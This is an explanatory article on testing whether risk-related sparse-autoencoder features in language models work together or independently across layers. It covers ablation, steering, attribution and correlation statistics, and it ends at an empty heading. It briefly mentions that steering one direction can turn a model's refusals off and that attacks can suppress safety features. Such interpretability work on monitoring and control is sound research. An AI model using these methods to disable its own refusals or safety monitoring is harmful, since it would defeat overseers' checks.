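# Do risk-related features in a language model form networks or act independently? Measuring and testing coordination across layers

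## What it means for features to act together or independently

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Researchers can identify patterns of activity in the network, called features, that accompany something recognisable, such as a lost bet or a harmful request. They can also change these features while the model runs. Some changes alter risky behaviour, so that the model bets less recklessly or answers a request it would otherwise have refused. Several features at different depths of the network are often linked to the same behaviour, and it is an open question whether they work as a group or each affect it separately.

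### Inside a language model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

On the way up, each token position has one running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at the word "bet" can carry something about the word "lost" from an earlier sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron)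 works on each position by itself and transforms what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention has added its part. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.) Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. What one layer writes stays available to all later ones unless one of them cancels it by writing the negative. A signal from layer 8 can therefore turn up unaltered at layer 20.

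Single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, are a poor choice for study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from an image classifier, in which Dreyer and colleagues found one neuron that responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has dimensions, so the things have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotation alone, applied to a set of perpendicular directions, would also make neurons polysemantic. On both accounts, it makes sense to look for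 a direction in the vector space, which may run across many neurons.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually find these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that they train on the model's activity at one place, often the residual stream after a given layer. It rewrites each activity vector $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a very long dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

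$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets weak responses to zero. The decoder, on the right, uses the nonzero entries to compute $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training rewards an accurate $\hat{x}$ and penalises the SAE for using many entries at once.

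The $i$-th entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$: how strongly the feature is present on this token. The $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $w_i$, is the feature's decoder direction: what the feature contributes to the vector when it is active. Put together,

$$x \approx b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

and this sum explains how researchers intervene. To remove a feature, which they call ablation, they can subtract $f_i(x)\,w_i$ from the stream. To steer with it, they add some multiple of $w_i$. As for scale, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, worked with an SAE of about 16,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. On average 41 of them were active at a time.

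People, or another language model, label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and the label can be badly wrong. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found features labelled as being about Scotland in groups they had extracted for the word "beautiful". Researchers also use the word "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that causally affect the model's behaviour, while in everyday SAE work it means any direction the SAE has learned, whether or not anyone has tested its effect. The broader sense is more useful when a feature's effect is still in doubt.

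*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation, while an SAE's features describe a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

### Six arrangements behind one correlation

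In a hypothetical example, a model plays a betting game in text, and researchers have found a feature at layer 8 labeled "has just lost money" and another at layer 20 labeled "raise the bet". Over many prompts, the two activations rise and fall together. After a loss, the model raises its bet on 60 prompts in 100. At least six arrangements would fit these observations.

The features may make *separate additive contributions*. Both are active because the prompt reports a loss, each pushes the bet upward through its own path, and neither effect depends on the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an ADDER gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, which breaks a model's internal wiring down into ADDER, OR and AND gates. Removing one feature takes away its share of the effect, and removing both takes away the sum.

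The two features may also be *one signal, copied* through the layers. Layer 8 writes a direction, the residual stream carries it forward, and the SAE at layer 20 picks it out again. The second label differs only because the labeller saw gambling texts in which a raise tended to follow a loss. Such copying is quite ordinary. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which most residual-stream features changed little from layer to layer. Deleting the signal at layer 8 turns off both features. Deleting it at layer 20 may not remove its effects, since the layers in between could already have acted on it.

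With a *common cause*, something earlier than both features, perhaps a general feature for gambling, activates them both. If only the layer-20 feature affects the bet, the loss feature still predicts the raise very well, but removing it doesn't change the bet. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a real example in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They wanted models to follow a supplied document over memorised facts, and found many features that correlated with doing so but had little effect when steered. They suggest that the features with a strong effect also activate these weak ones. The common cause may even affect the bet by a third route, with neither feature in the betting pair contributing. Removing both would then leave the bet unchanged.

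*Redundancy* is the OR gate, where either feature alone is enough to produce the raise. If an experimenter removes one feature at a time, the other still produces the raise, so the experimenter will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat a weak effect from a single ablation as a possible sign of redundancy.

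In a *chain*, the model computes the later feature from the earlier one. An MLP in one of layers 9 to 20 reads the loss signal and writes a new direction, "raise the bet", which then affects the output. Removing either feature stops the effect, and removing both does no more. Laptev and colleagues tested for such links by deleting an earlier feature and checking whether the later feature presumed to depend on it switched off. The loss feature may also affect the bet through a separate path, in which case removing it does more than removing the "raise the bet" feature.

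The last case is *synergy*, or an AND gate, in which a later component responds only when both features are present, so neither has any effect without the other. Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that AND gates often connected paths with different but equally necessary functions. A registered loss and a disposition to raise could plausibly be such a pair.

Suppose also that the model would raise its bet on only 20 prompts in 100 without any contribution from the pair, and that in the common-cause case, only the layer-20 feature of the two affects the bet. Removing features might then give the following results.

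| Arrangement | Raises per 100 with early feature removed | With later feature removed | With both removed | Later feature's activity once the early one is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate additive contributions | 45 | 35 | 20 | unchanged |
| One signal, copied | 20 | 35 | 20 | gone |
| Common cause | 60 | 20 | 20 | unchanged |
| Redundancy | 60 | 60 | 20 | unchanged |
| Chain | 20 | 20 | 20 | gone |
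| Synergy | 20 | 20 | 20 | unchanged |

The chain and the synergistic pair give identical betting figures. An experimenter can tell them apart only by removing the earlier feature and measuring the later feature itself. This measurement does not distinguish a chain from a copied signal, because those two differ in what the intervening layers do.

More than one of the six can also apply to the same pair of features. Copying, a common cause and a chain explain why two features are active together, while additivity, redundancy and synergy describe how their effects on the bet combine. Describing a real pair can therefore take one term from each group. For instance, two features with a common cause may be redundant, and a leaky chain may be partly additive.

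### Why correlation cannot decide

A correlation coefficient compares the activations of two features over the same tokens or prompts. All six arrangements can produce the same activations, since in each of them a prompt that reports a loss activates both features. Collecting more prompts of the same kind makes the coefficient more precise but does not show which arrangement is present. More varied prompts help a little. If the later feature stays inactive in a story about lost money where no further bet is possible, it is less likely to be simply copying the earlier one, but this does not show how either feature affects the bet. Layer order also helps a little, because layer 20 cannot influence layer 8 while the model processes a given token. This rules out influence in one direction but does not establish it in the other. Artefacts of the SAE, such as duplicate features, can add further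 correlations.

Reading the model's connections directly can also mislead, because some of them have no useful function. An Anthropic note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined how strongly each component of a one-layer model feeds each other component. The token "IN" had its strongest next-token connection to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Such connections arise because many signals share one narrow stream, and a diagram of every connection would include them. Attribution graphs narrow the set of connections by tracing influence on a particular prompt, but their links still need testing by intervention.

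Researchers now use the word "network" for both a pattern of coactivation and a causal mechanism. Li and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active in the same stretch of 256 tokens and called the groups functional "lobes", by analogy with the brain. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, call sets of neurons that are active together "functional networks" and use them as a fingerprint to detect whether one model derives from another. Coactivation is sufficient for this purpose. Deng and colleagues linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B when their correlation exceeded 0.9, then ablated the resulting groups to test their effect on the model's answers. Typically two or three groups had a much larger effect than the rest. When they removed the group for China and amplified the one for Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja" to a question about China's capital.

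Neuroscientists use "functional connectivity" to mean a statistical dependence between the activity of brain regions, and "effective connectivity" to mean the influence that one region exerts on another. In the terms that follow, "functional" instead refers to influence.

A *candidate network* is a group of features found by correlation or coactivation but not yet tested. A *functional network* is a group for which interventions have shown either that the features jointly affect a behaviour or that some of them influence others. A joint effect is the weaker evidence of coordination, because removing five features that contribute independently will also have a large effect. To show coordination, the experimenter must compare the effect of removing all the features with the effects of removing each one alone, or remove some and measure how the others change.

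### What depends on the answer

Developers may want to change a risky behaviour or monitor for it, and the right feature for one job can be wrong for the other. If the betting pair has a common cause, monitoring the loss feature can help detect the behaviour, but changing that feature won't affect it. If the features are redundant, changing only one won't stop the behaviour, and monitoring only one will miss cases where only the other is active. In a chain, changing one feature is enough, and monitoring the earlier one gives earlier warning. With synergy, changing one feature is also enough, but monitoring either alone will raise false alarms.

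Researchers can switch a model's refusal of harmful requests on or off with a single direction, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make the direction the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Altering every correlated feature to be sure of including the right ones can also work less well than altering just one, as Zhang and colleagues found in two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Their best result came from eight features chosen for their influence on one another, which worked better together than any of the eight did alone.

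## Checking that each feature changes the behaviour

A study of several layers can start with hundreds of thousands of SAE features. Researchers narrow these down by looking for features that are more active when the behaviour occurs, estimating which of them affect the output, and then altering the most promising ones while the model runs. A feature is causally validated if altering it changes the behaviour more than altering suitable control features does.

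### Comparing risky and safe cases

Screening begins with two groups of cases, such as decisions in which the model raised its bet and decisions in which it did not. For each feature, the researcher calculates an effect size, commonly Cohen's $d$:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar f_i^{\,\text{risky}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{safe}}}{s_i}$$

where the numerator is the difference in the feature's average activation and $s_i$ is its standard deviation within the groups.

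The choice of safe cases matters because, if they are all recipes, the largest differences will belong to features for gambling as a topic. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, dealt with this problem when they studied why small models fall into a stock vocabulary on introspective questions. They compared replies that used the vocabulary with two other sets, replies that avoided it on the same questions and replies about recipes and car repair, and averaged the two contrasts.

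The number of features is a second difficulty. Testing 32,768 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 1,600 apparent discoveries even if none were linked to the behaviour. Researchers therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the features they accept. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks all $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the target rate, and accepts every feature up to that rank. With $q = 0.1$, about one in ten accepted features may be a false discovery.

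*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied another method, knockoffs, to the 512 most active features at one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model. Each feature got an artificial twin that had the same correlations with the other features but no information about whether a film review was positive. A feature passed if a classifier relied on it sufficiently more than on its twin, and 129 did at $q = 0.1$. Features with a weak association can also fail this test, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal is too strong. The method also assumed that activations roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero.

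Passing such a test establishes an association, but with many prompts even a small association can pass. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often a strong association comes with a causal effect. It took the features most concentrated on a particular next token in two Pythia models and removed each one. A feature passed if removing it harmed the prediction of that token more than other predictions. Of 405 features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. A strong association is therefore useful evidence of a causal effect, but does not establish one.

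### Removing, replacing and adding a feature

The most direct test is ablation, which Liu and Deng (2026) perform in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* by setting a feature's activation to zero. Researchers disagree about whether zero is the right value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary for components such as attention heads, because nothing makes it their neutral state. The objection is weaker for SAE features, since most are at zero on most tokens. It still applies to features that are nearly always active, and Enkhbayar's top-ranked feature was active on 74% of inputs.

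Mean ablation replaces the feature's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. If a general gambling feature is equally active on every betting prompt, replacing it with its average over those prompts changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes it. Mean ablation is therefore better for testing why the model raised on one betting prompt and not on another, and zero ablation is better for testing whether recognising a bet matters at all.

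A feature's average may be a value the feature never takes. For example, a feature that is active at strength 10 on 5% of prompts, and inactive on the rest, has a mean of 0.5. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a subtler problem that arises when averages are calculated separately for each token position. If only the longest prompt reaches the last position, the average there is just that prompt's own value.

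Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, which avoids unnatural values. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled option for this reason. The paper also notes that resample ablation averages the effects of many substitutions, whereas mean ablation measures the effect of substituting one average value. The two results can differ widely if the model responds nonlinearly.

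Activation patching with a counterfactual prompt is more specific. The researcher writes two prompts that differ only in whether the last bet won or lost, then copies the feature's value from one run into the other. Putting the "won" value into the "lost" run tests whether the raise disappears, and the reverse tests whether it appears. The rest of the story stays the same, so the result concerns the loss itself, but the method requires a suitable pair of prompts. For sparse features, zero is a reasonable default replacement value, but a counterfactual value is better where a natural pair exists. Repeating the main experiment with a second replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did, shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of value.

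Steering tests what a feature's direction can do, which may differ from what the feature did on the original prompts. The strength has to suit the model because the size of the residual stream varies between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that its average length was about 1,577 at the layer they steered in Qwen3-1.7B and only 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Trying several strengths is also worthwhile. One Qwen feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", and the unsteered model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of replies to questions about its identity. Strong negative steering reduced this to 3.1%, as the label would suggest, but positive steering also reduced it, to 34.4% at a medium strength and to zero at a high one.

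### Estimating thousands of effects at once

Each of these tests requires a new run of the model for every feature. Attribution gives a cheap estimate instead. Let $M$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of raising the bet, and let $h$ be the residual stream. If the researcher changes feature $i$ from its current value $f_i$ to a reference value $f_i^{\text{ref}}$, then to first order

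$$\Delta M_i \approx -\left(f_i - f_i^{\text{ref}}\right)\left(w_i \cdot \nabla_h M\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h M$ measures how $M$ responds to a tiny change in the stream. With zero as the reference, the estimated change in $M$ is the feature's activation times the gradient along the feature's direction, with a minus sign because the feature is removed. One backward pass gives the gradient for every feature at that layer.

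*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses this formula to address a weakness in OpenAI's earlier method. That method compared a model before and after fine-tuning, picked the features whose activations differed most, and steered only with those. The features that differ most need not cause the behaviour, so the ones that do may never be tested by steering. The same problem arises when comparing groups of prompts, where a common cause can produce a large difference.

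Their replacement uses a single model and pairs of completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. They calculate each feature's attribution for both completions, using the feature's average value as the reference, and rank features by the difference between the two attributions. As a separate check on the ranking, they steer with the top 100 features and have another model grade the results. In both case studies, the top 100 by attribution difference included more features that could change the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference, and the average change was larger.

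Attribution can be badly wrong where the model's response is curved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to $1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.993, but the function has saturated by $x = 1$, where its slope is only 0.034, so activation times gradient makes an important input look irrelevant. *AtP* (2024) describes another cause of false negatives, in which a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel in the gradient. Attribution can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found a weak relation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates too large by about a factor of two.

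In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of attribution patching's error to the layers after the altered component. For a change $\delta$, the main term that attribution leaves out is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution.

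One proposed check is to divide the size of the missing term by the size of the estimate, and to distrust the estimate if the ratio exceeds 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The main tests used attention heads and neurons, and an SAE's encoder may add further curvature. Attribution is useful for deciding which features to test first, but a low score is weak grounds for discarding a feature.

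### Controls for a single feature

Almost any large change to the residual stream alters the output. He and colleagues found that steering with a random feature brought refusals close to zero on both safe and harmful prompts. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily have labelled the feature "compliance".

Comparing a feature with random directions of equal size controls for the amount of disturbance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 50 random directions, at a strength that changed the stream's length and angle about as much as their feature did. These directions alone cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third, so researchers need to check whether the feature does something that random directions of the same size do not.

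Matched random features are a stricter control than random directions, which may not resemble anything the model uses. They should come from the same layer as the chosen feature and have similar activation strengths. Liu and Deng also required the control to be active on the same token. In 88–100% of their pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the chosen feature changed the score of its associated token more than removing the control did.

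A feature should be tested on different prompts from those used to choose it, since chance patterns in the original prompts helped to select it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train the SAE, 20% to choose features and 20% for interventions. Confidence intervals should account for the fact that replies to the same prompt can be similar, for instance by resampling whole prompts.

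Researchers can learn little from a fall in risky betting if the model has also stopped writing sentences. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed that the usual automatic checks, which look for very short replies and repeated words, miss much of this damage. At the moderate steering strength that reduced self-disclaimers to 34.4%, those checks flagged none of the 96 replies. However, only 12 replies had no repeated phrases and a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 before steering. Researchers therefore need to measure vocabulary variety and repeated phrases, and read a sample of replies.

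Researchers must correct for the number of interventions as well as for the earlier group comparison. A null result also needs a control to show that the test can detect a real effect. *Null Controls* built directions that should affect the chosen token. Its test detected 90% of them in the smaller Pythia model. In the larger one, the directions often had the wrong effect, so they could not validate the test.

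### Two audits from 2026

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used synthetic data with known true features. A tiny model compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately weak one on the model's activity, and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. To test causation, Bal presented one true feature at a time, removed its matching SAE feature, and compared the drop in the true feature's output with the average change in the others. Bal calls this ratio specificity.

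In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were causally inert. They never became active when the true feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 were inert. Across both SAEs, similarity of direction correlated with the logarithm of specificity at $r = 0.657$, so it accounted for less than half of the variation.

The 17 features are counted out of all 22 best matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, although the abstract presents them as 77% of the features that pass it. In a later run with tighter control of randomness, 3 of the 18 matches above the threshold were inert in the weak SAE, and the count in the good one was again 2 of 22.

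The two inert matches in the good SAE matched the true directions almost exactly, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The tiny model had stored pairs of true features as opposite ends of one axis. The SAE learned one direction for each axis, and its encoder responded only to the positive end. Steering in the negative direction still produced the other feature, with high specificity. A feature can therefore fail every ablation test and still work for steering.

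In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six real models and three SAE families. They focused on features that respond to one word and its variants, because the expected effect of these features is obvious. They set each such feature to zero and measured the change in the word's logit, its raw score before the model calculates probabilities. As controls, they used other features from the same SAE whose average activations were within a factor of two of the tested feature's. Zeroing the single-word features lowered the logit more than zeroing the controls did in 178 of the 208 layers in the full-depth tests, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

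The effects were often tiny. In Gemma-2-2B with Google's SAEs, all 26 layers passed the significance test, yet the median feature lowered its word's logit by only 0.0024, compared with 0.00006 for controls, reducing the word's odds by about 0.2%. A screen for risky behaviour therefore needs a minimum effect size as well as a significance test.

The results also varied with the SAE. After ablation, the word kept roughly its original rank for 96–98% of features with the Llama SAEs, compared with 62–71% in the Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues interpret a stable rank as a sign that other features compensate. They attribute the gap to the SAE family, but they tested the Llama SAEs only on Llama-based models, so the models could be responsible. Their comparison of two SAE families on Gemma is firmer evidence. Removing the feature for "al" at layer 22 lowered the logit for "al" by 0.38 with one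 family and by 2.72 with the other. A causal result therefore applies only to a feature of the SAE tested, and researchers have to repeat the test when they change the SAE.

### What one-at-a-time screening misses

Testing features one at a time distorts the later test of whether they work together, though it is sensible when there are thousands of them. The distortion is clearest when features are redundant. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose $x$ is the sum of two features, each with the value 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so attribution gives both features a score of zero. Removing either one leaves $x = 1$ and the output unchanged, so ablating them one at a time shows no effect either, although removing both brings the output to zero.

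Something similar seems to happen in real models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that they could suppress one at a time without disturbing the model's recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three at the same setting, 7 of 72 replies contained placeholder codes in place of content, compared with none of 360 replies across five comparison trios. Later layers can also compensate for a removal, which *The Hydra Effect* calls self-repair.

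Synergistic features are easier to find by ablation than by steering, provided both are active. Steering with one on a safe prompt will do nothing if the other is inactive. Averaging over prompts can also hide their effect. If a pair adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a raise but both features are active on only one prompt in 20, removing one changes the overall rate by 2 points.

Ablating a feature that is inactive on the test prompts changes nothing, even if the feature would affect behaviour when active. This matters for safety features that an attack has suppressed. *Null Controls* also activated features where they were normally inactive, and 65% had the expected effect, compared with 45% under ablation. In total, 70% had the expected effect in at least one of the two tests.

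The list of features that pass is therefore biased towards those whose effects do not depend on a partner, and a later finding that they act independently may partly reflect how researchers chose them. The list can also contain the same signal more than once, because copies at several layers may each pass. It is better to keep a second list of unresolved features, which have a strong association but no effect of their own, and include them in the group tests.

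### The minimum record for each feature

The later analysis needs activations for each prompt, not just averages, because correlations depend on the individual values. It also needs the results of failed tests.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity | Model and SAE versions, layer, feature number and decoder direction |
| Activity | Activation on each prompt and token position, in risky, safe and unrelated cases |
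| Association | Effect size, number of features compared and method of correction |
| Intervention | Ablation, patching or steering; replacement value or range of strengths; positions altered |
| Effect | Change in the behaviour on held-out prompts, with its uncertainty, separately for removal and activation |
| Controls | The same measurements for random directions and matched features, and the coherence of the output |
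| Status | Validated, unresolved, or no effect in a test shown to detect real ones |

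## Measuring correlations among features across layers

Once researchers have a list of features that affect a behaviour, they can use the recorded activations to find pairs that tend to be active together. Measuring these correlations takes far less compute than intervening on the features and helps researchers decide which pairs to test, but it cannot establish that one feature influences another. The results depend on several choices researchers make before they calculate any coefficient.

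### What to compare

The unit of observation can be a token, a sentence, a whole prompt or a decision. For betting, the decision is the natural unit because each one gives the researcher a single choice to compare with the features.

Two features are more likely to appear together in a larger unit of text. A feature active on a random 0.5% of tokens will appear at least once in 72% of 256-token blocks, the unit that Li and colleagues used for their "lobes". The true figure is lower because real features cluster in certain texts. Even so, two features in the same block may share only a topic. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, counted the same features in a biology textbook by sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter. Counting at several scales is a useful check because a common topic is the more likely explanation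 when two features share chapters but hardly ever sentences.

If tokens are the unit, researchers must also decide which positions to compare. Comparing both features at the same token works for a signal that the residual stream carries upward, but it misses information that attention moves between tokens. For example, the loss feature may be active on the word "lost", and the "raise the bet" feature only on the last token before the bet. Their same-token correlation will then be close to zero even if the first drives the second. Researchers can instead take each feature's highest activation within the current round, or compare the loss feature at "lost" with the "raise the bet" feature at the last token. They can leave out pairs where the earlier-layer feature is at a later token, because a feature cannot influence one at an earlier token.

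The last choice is whether to correlate activation strengths or simple on-off records. An on-off record needs a threshold, and using the same threshold for every feature suits some badly because their ranges differ widely. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, therefore counted a feature as active when it reached 20% of its own maximum over 17.5 million tokens. However, one extreme value can raise this threshold above most of a feature's ordinary activity.

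SAEs can also drop a weak feature for a single token. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that a typical feature returned after exactly one token of inactivity in 5–11% of its active runs. These gaps matter less when activity is recorded for each decision rather than for each token.

### Coefficients when most values are zero

Pearson's correlation compares the strengths $x_t$ and $y_t$ of two features over observations $t$:

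$$r=\frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2\,\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}}$$

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks. The phi coefficient applies it to on-off values, and needs only counts. Let $N$ be the number of observations, $n_A$ and $n_B$ the number in which each feature is active, $n_{11}$ the number in which both are, $n_{00}$ the number in which neither is, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers in which only A or only B is. Phi, Jaccard similarity and pointwise mutual information (PMI) are then

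$$\varphi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}},\qquad J=\frac{n_{11}}{n_A+n_B-n_{11}},\qquad \mathrm{PMI}=\log_2\frac{N\,n_{11}}{n_A\,n_B}$$

The Jaccard index of two features is the number of observations in which both are active divided by the number in which at least one is active. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the number of observations in which both are active and the number expected if the features were independent. Each additional bit of PMI means that this ratio doubles.

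Suppose that in 10,000 decisions feature A is active 200 times, feature B 300 times, and both 60 times. If they were unrelated, the expected overlap would be $200 \times 300 / 10{,}000 = 6$. A is active alone in 140 decisions, B alone in 240, and neither in 9,560, so

$$\varphi=\frac{60\times 9560-140\times 240}{\sqrt{200\times 9800\times 300\times 9700}}\approx 0.23$$

| Measure | This pair | If unrelated | Highest possible at these activity rates |
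|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.23 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Jaccard | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| PMI | 3.3 bits | 0 | 5.1 bits |
| Share of A's decisions in which B is active | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Simple matching (share of decisions in which A and B agree) | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.990 |

Simple matching is nearly useless here because almost all the agreement comes from decisions where neither feature is active. Jaccard similarity ignores those decisions but doesn't correct for chance overlap. Two unrelated features that are each active in 90% of decisions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.82.

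Phi allows for chance, but it can reach 1 only if the two features are equally common. Even if B were active every time A was, phi would be only 0.81. Li and colleagues compared five on-off measures at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and found that groups based on phi best matched the geometry of the features' decoder directions.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) exaggerates rare coincidences. If two features are each active only once in 10,000 decisions, and on the same decision, their PMI is 13.3 bits, based on a single event. If two features are never active together, their PMI is minus infinity. Researchers who use PMI therefore need a minimum count.

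Pearson's correlation is sensitive to a few strong activations. Suppose every activation in the example has strength 1, so that Pearson's $r$ equals phi. If both features instead have strength 20 on one of their 60 shared decisions, $r$ rises from 0.23 to 0.71. Replacing each value $x$ with $\log(1+x)$ reduces this sensitivity.

Spearman's correlation resists extreme values, but with sparse features it mostly measures the same thing as phi. All 9,800 zeros for A share a rank of about 4,900, while the 200 active values take ranks 9,801 to 10,000. This gap is so much larger than the differences in rank among active values that activation strength barely affects the result. A researcher can test whether the two features' strengths rise together by calculating Spearman's correlation over only the 60 decisions where both are active, but with so few decisions the standard error is about 0.13.

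### A small coefficient with a large z

A phi of 0.23 looks modest, yet chance is a very poor explanation for it. If the features were unrelated and the decisions independent, the number of shared decisions would have a mean of 6 and a variance of

$$\frac{n_A\,n_B\,(N-n_A)(N-n_B)}{N^2(N-1)}\approx 5.70$$

The standard deviation is therefore 2.39, and the observed 60 lies $z = 54/2.39 \approx 22.6$ standard deviations above the mean.

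Phi measures how strongly the two features are associated, and $z$ measures the evidence that they are associated at all. For on-off data, $z=\varphi\sqrt{N-1}$, so the same phi gives a larger $z$ with more data. With a million decisions, a phi of 0.01 would give a $z$ of 10. In the example, the overlap is ten times what chance would produce, but B is inactive in 70% of the decisions where A is active. Researchers should rule out chance first and then rank the remaining pairs by the size of phi.

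### Ninety-seven thousand pairs

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. A betting study with 441 features, for example, would have $441\times 440/2 = 97{,}020$ pairs to test. If no two features were related, about 4,850 pairs would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and a diagram of those pairs could look like a dense network.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is also used to screen single features, corrects for testing many pairs. With a target false discovery rate of 0.1, if only one pair passes, its p-value must be no higher than about one in a million. If 2,000 pairs pass, the largest of their p-values can be up to 0.002, and about 200 of the pairs may be false discoveries. A Bonferroni correction, which limits the probability of even one false discovery to 5%, would require every p-value to be below 0.0000005.

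The tests are not independent, because each feature belongs to 440 pairs. Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate under some common kinds of positive dependence. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls it under any dependence, but here it would divide the target rate by about 12 and miss many real associations. Both procedures also require correct p-values, and dependence between observations can make p-values far too small.

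### Why whole games and documents must stay together

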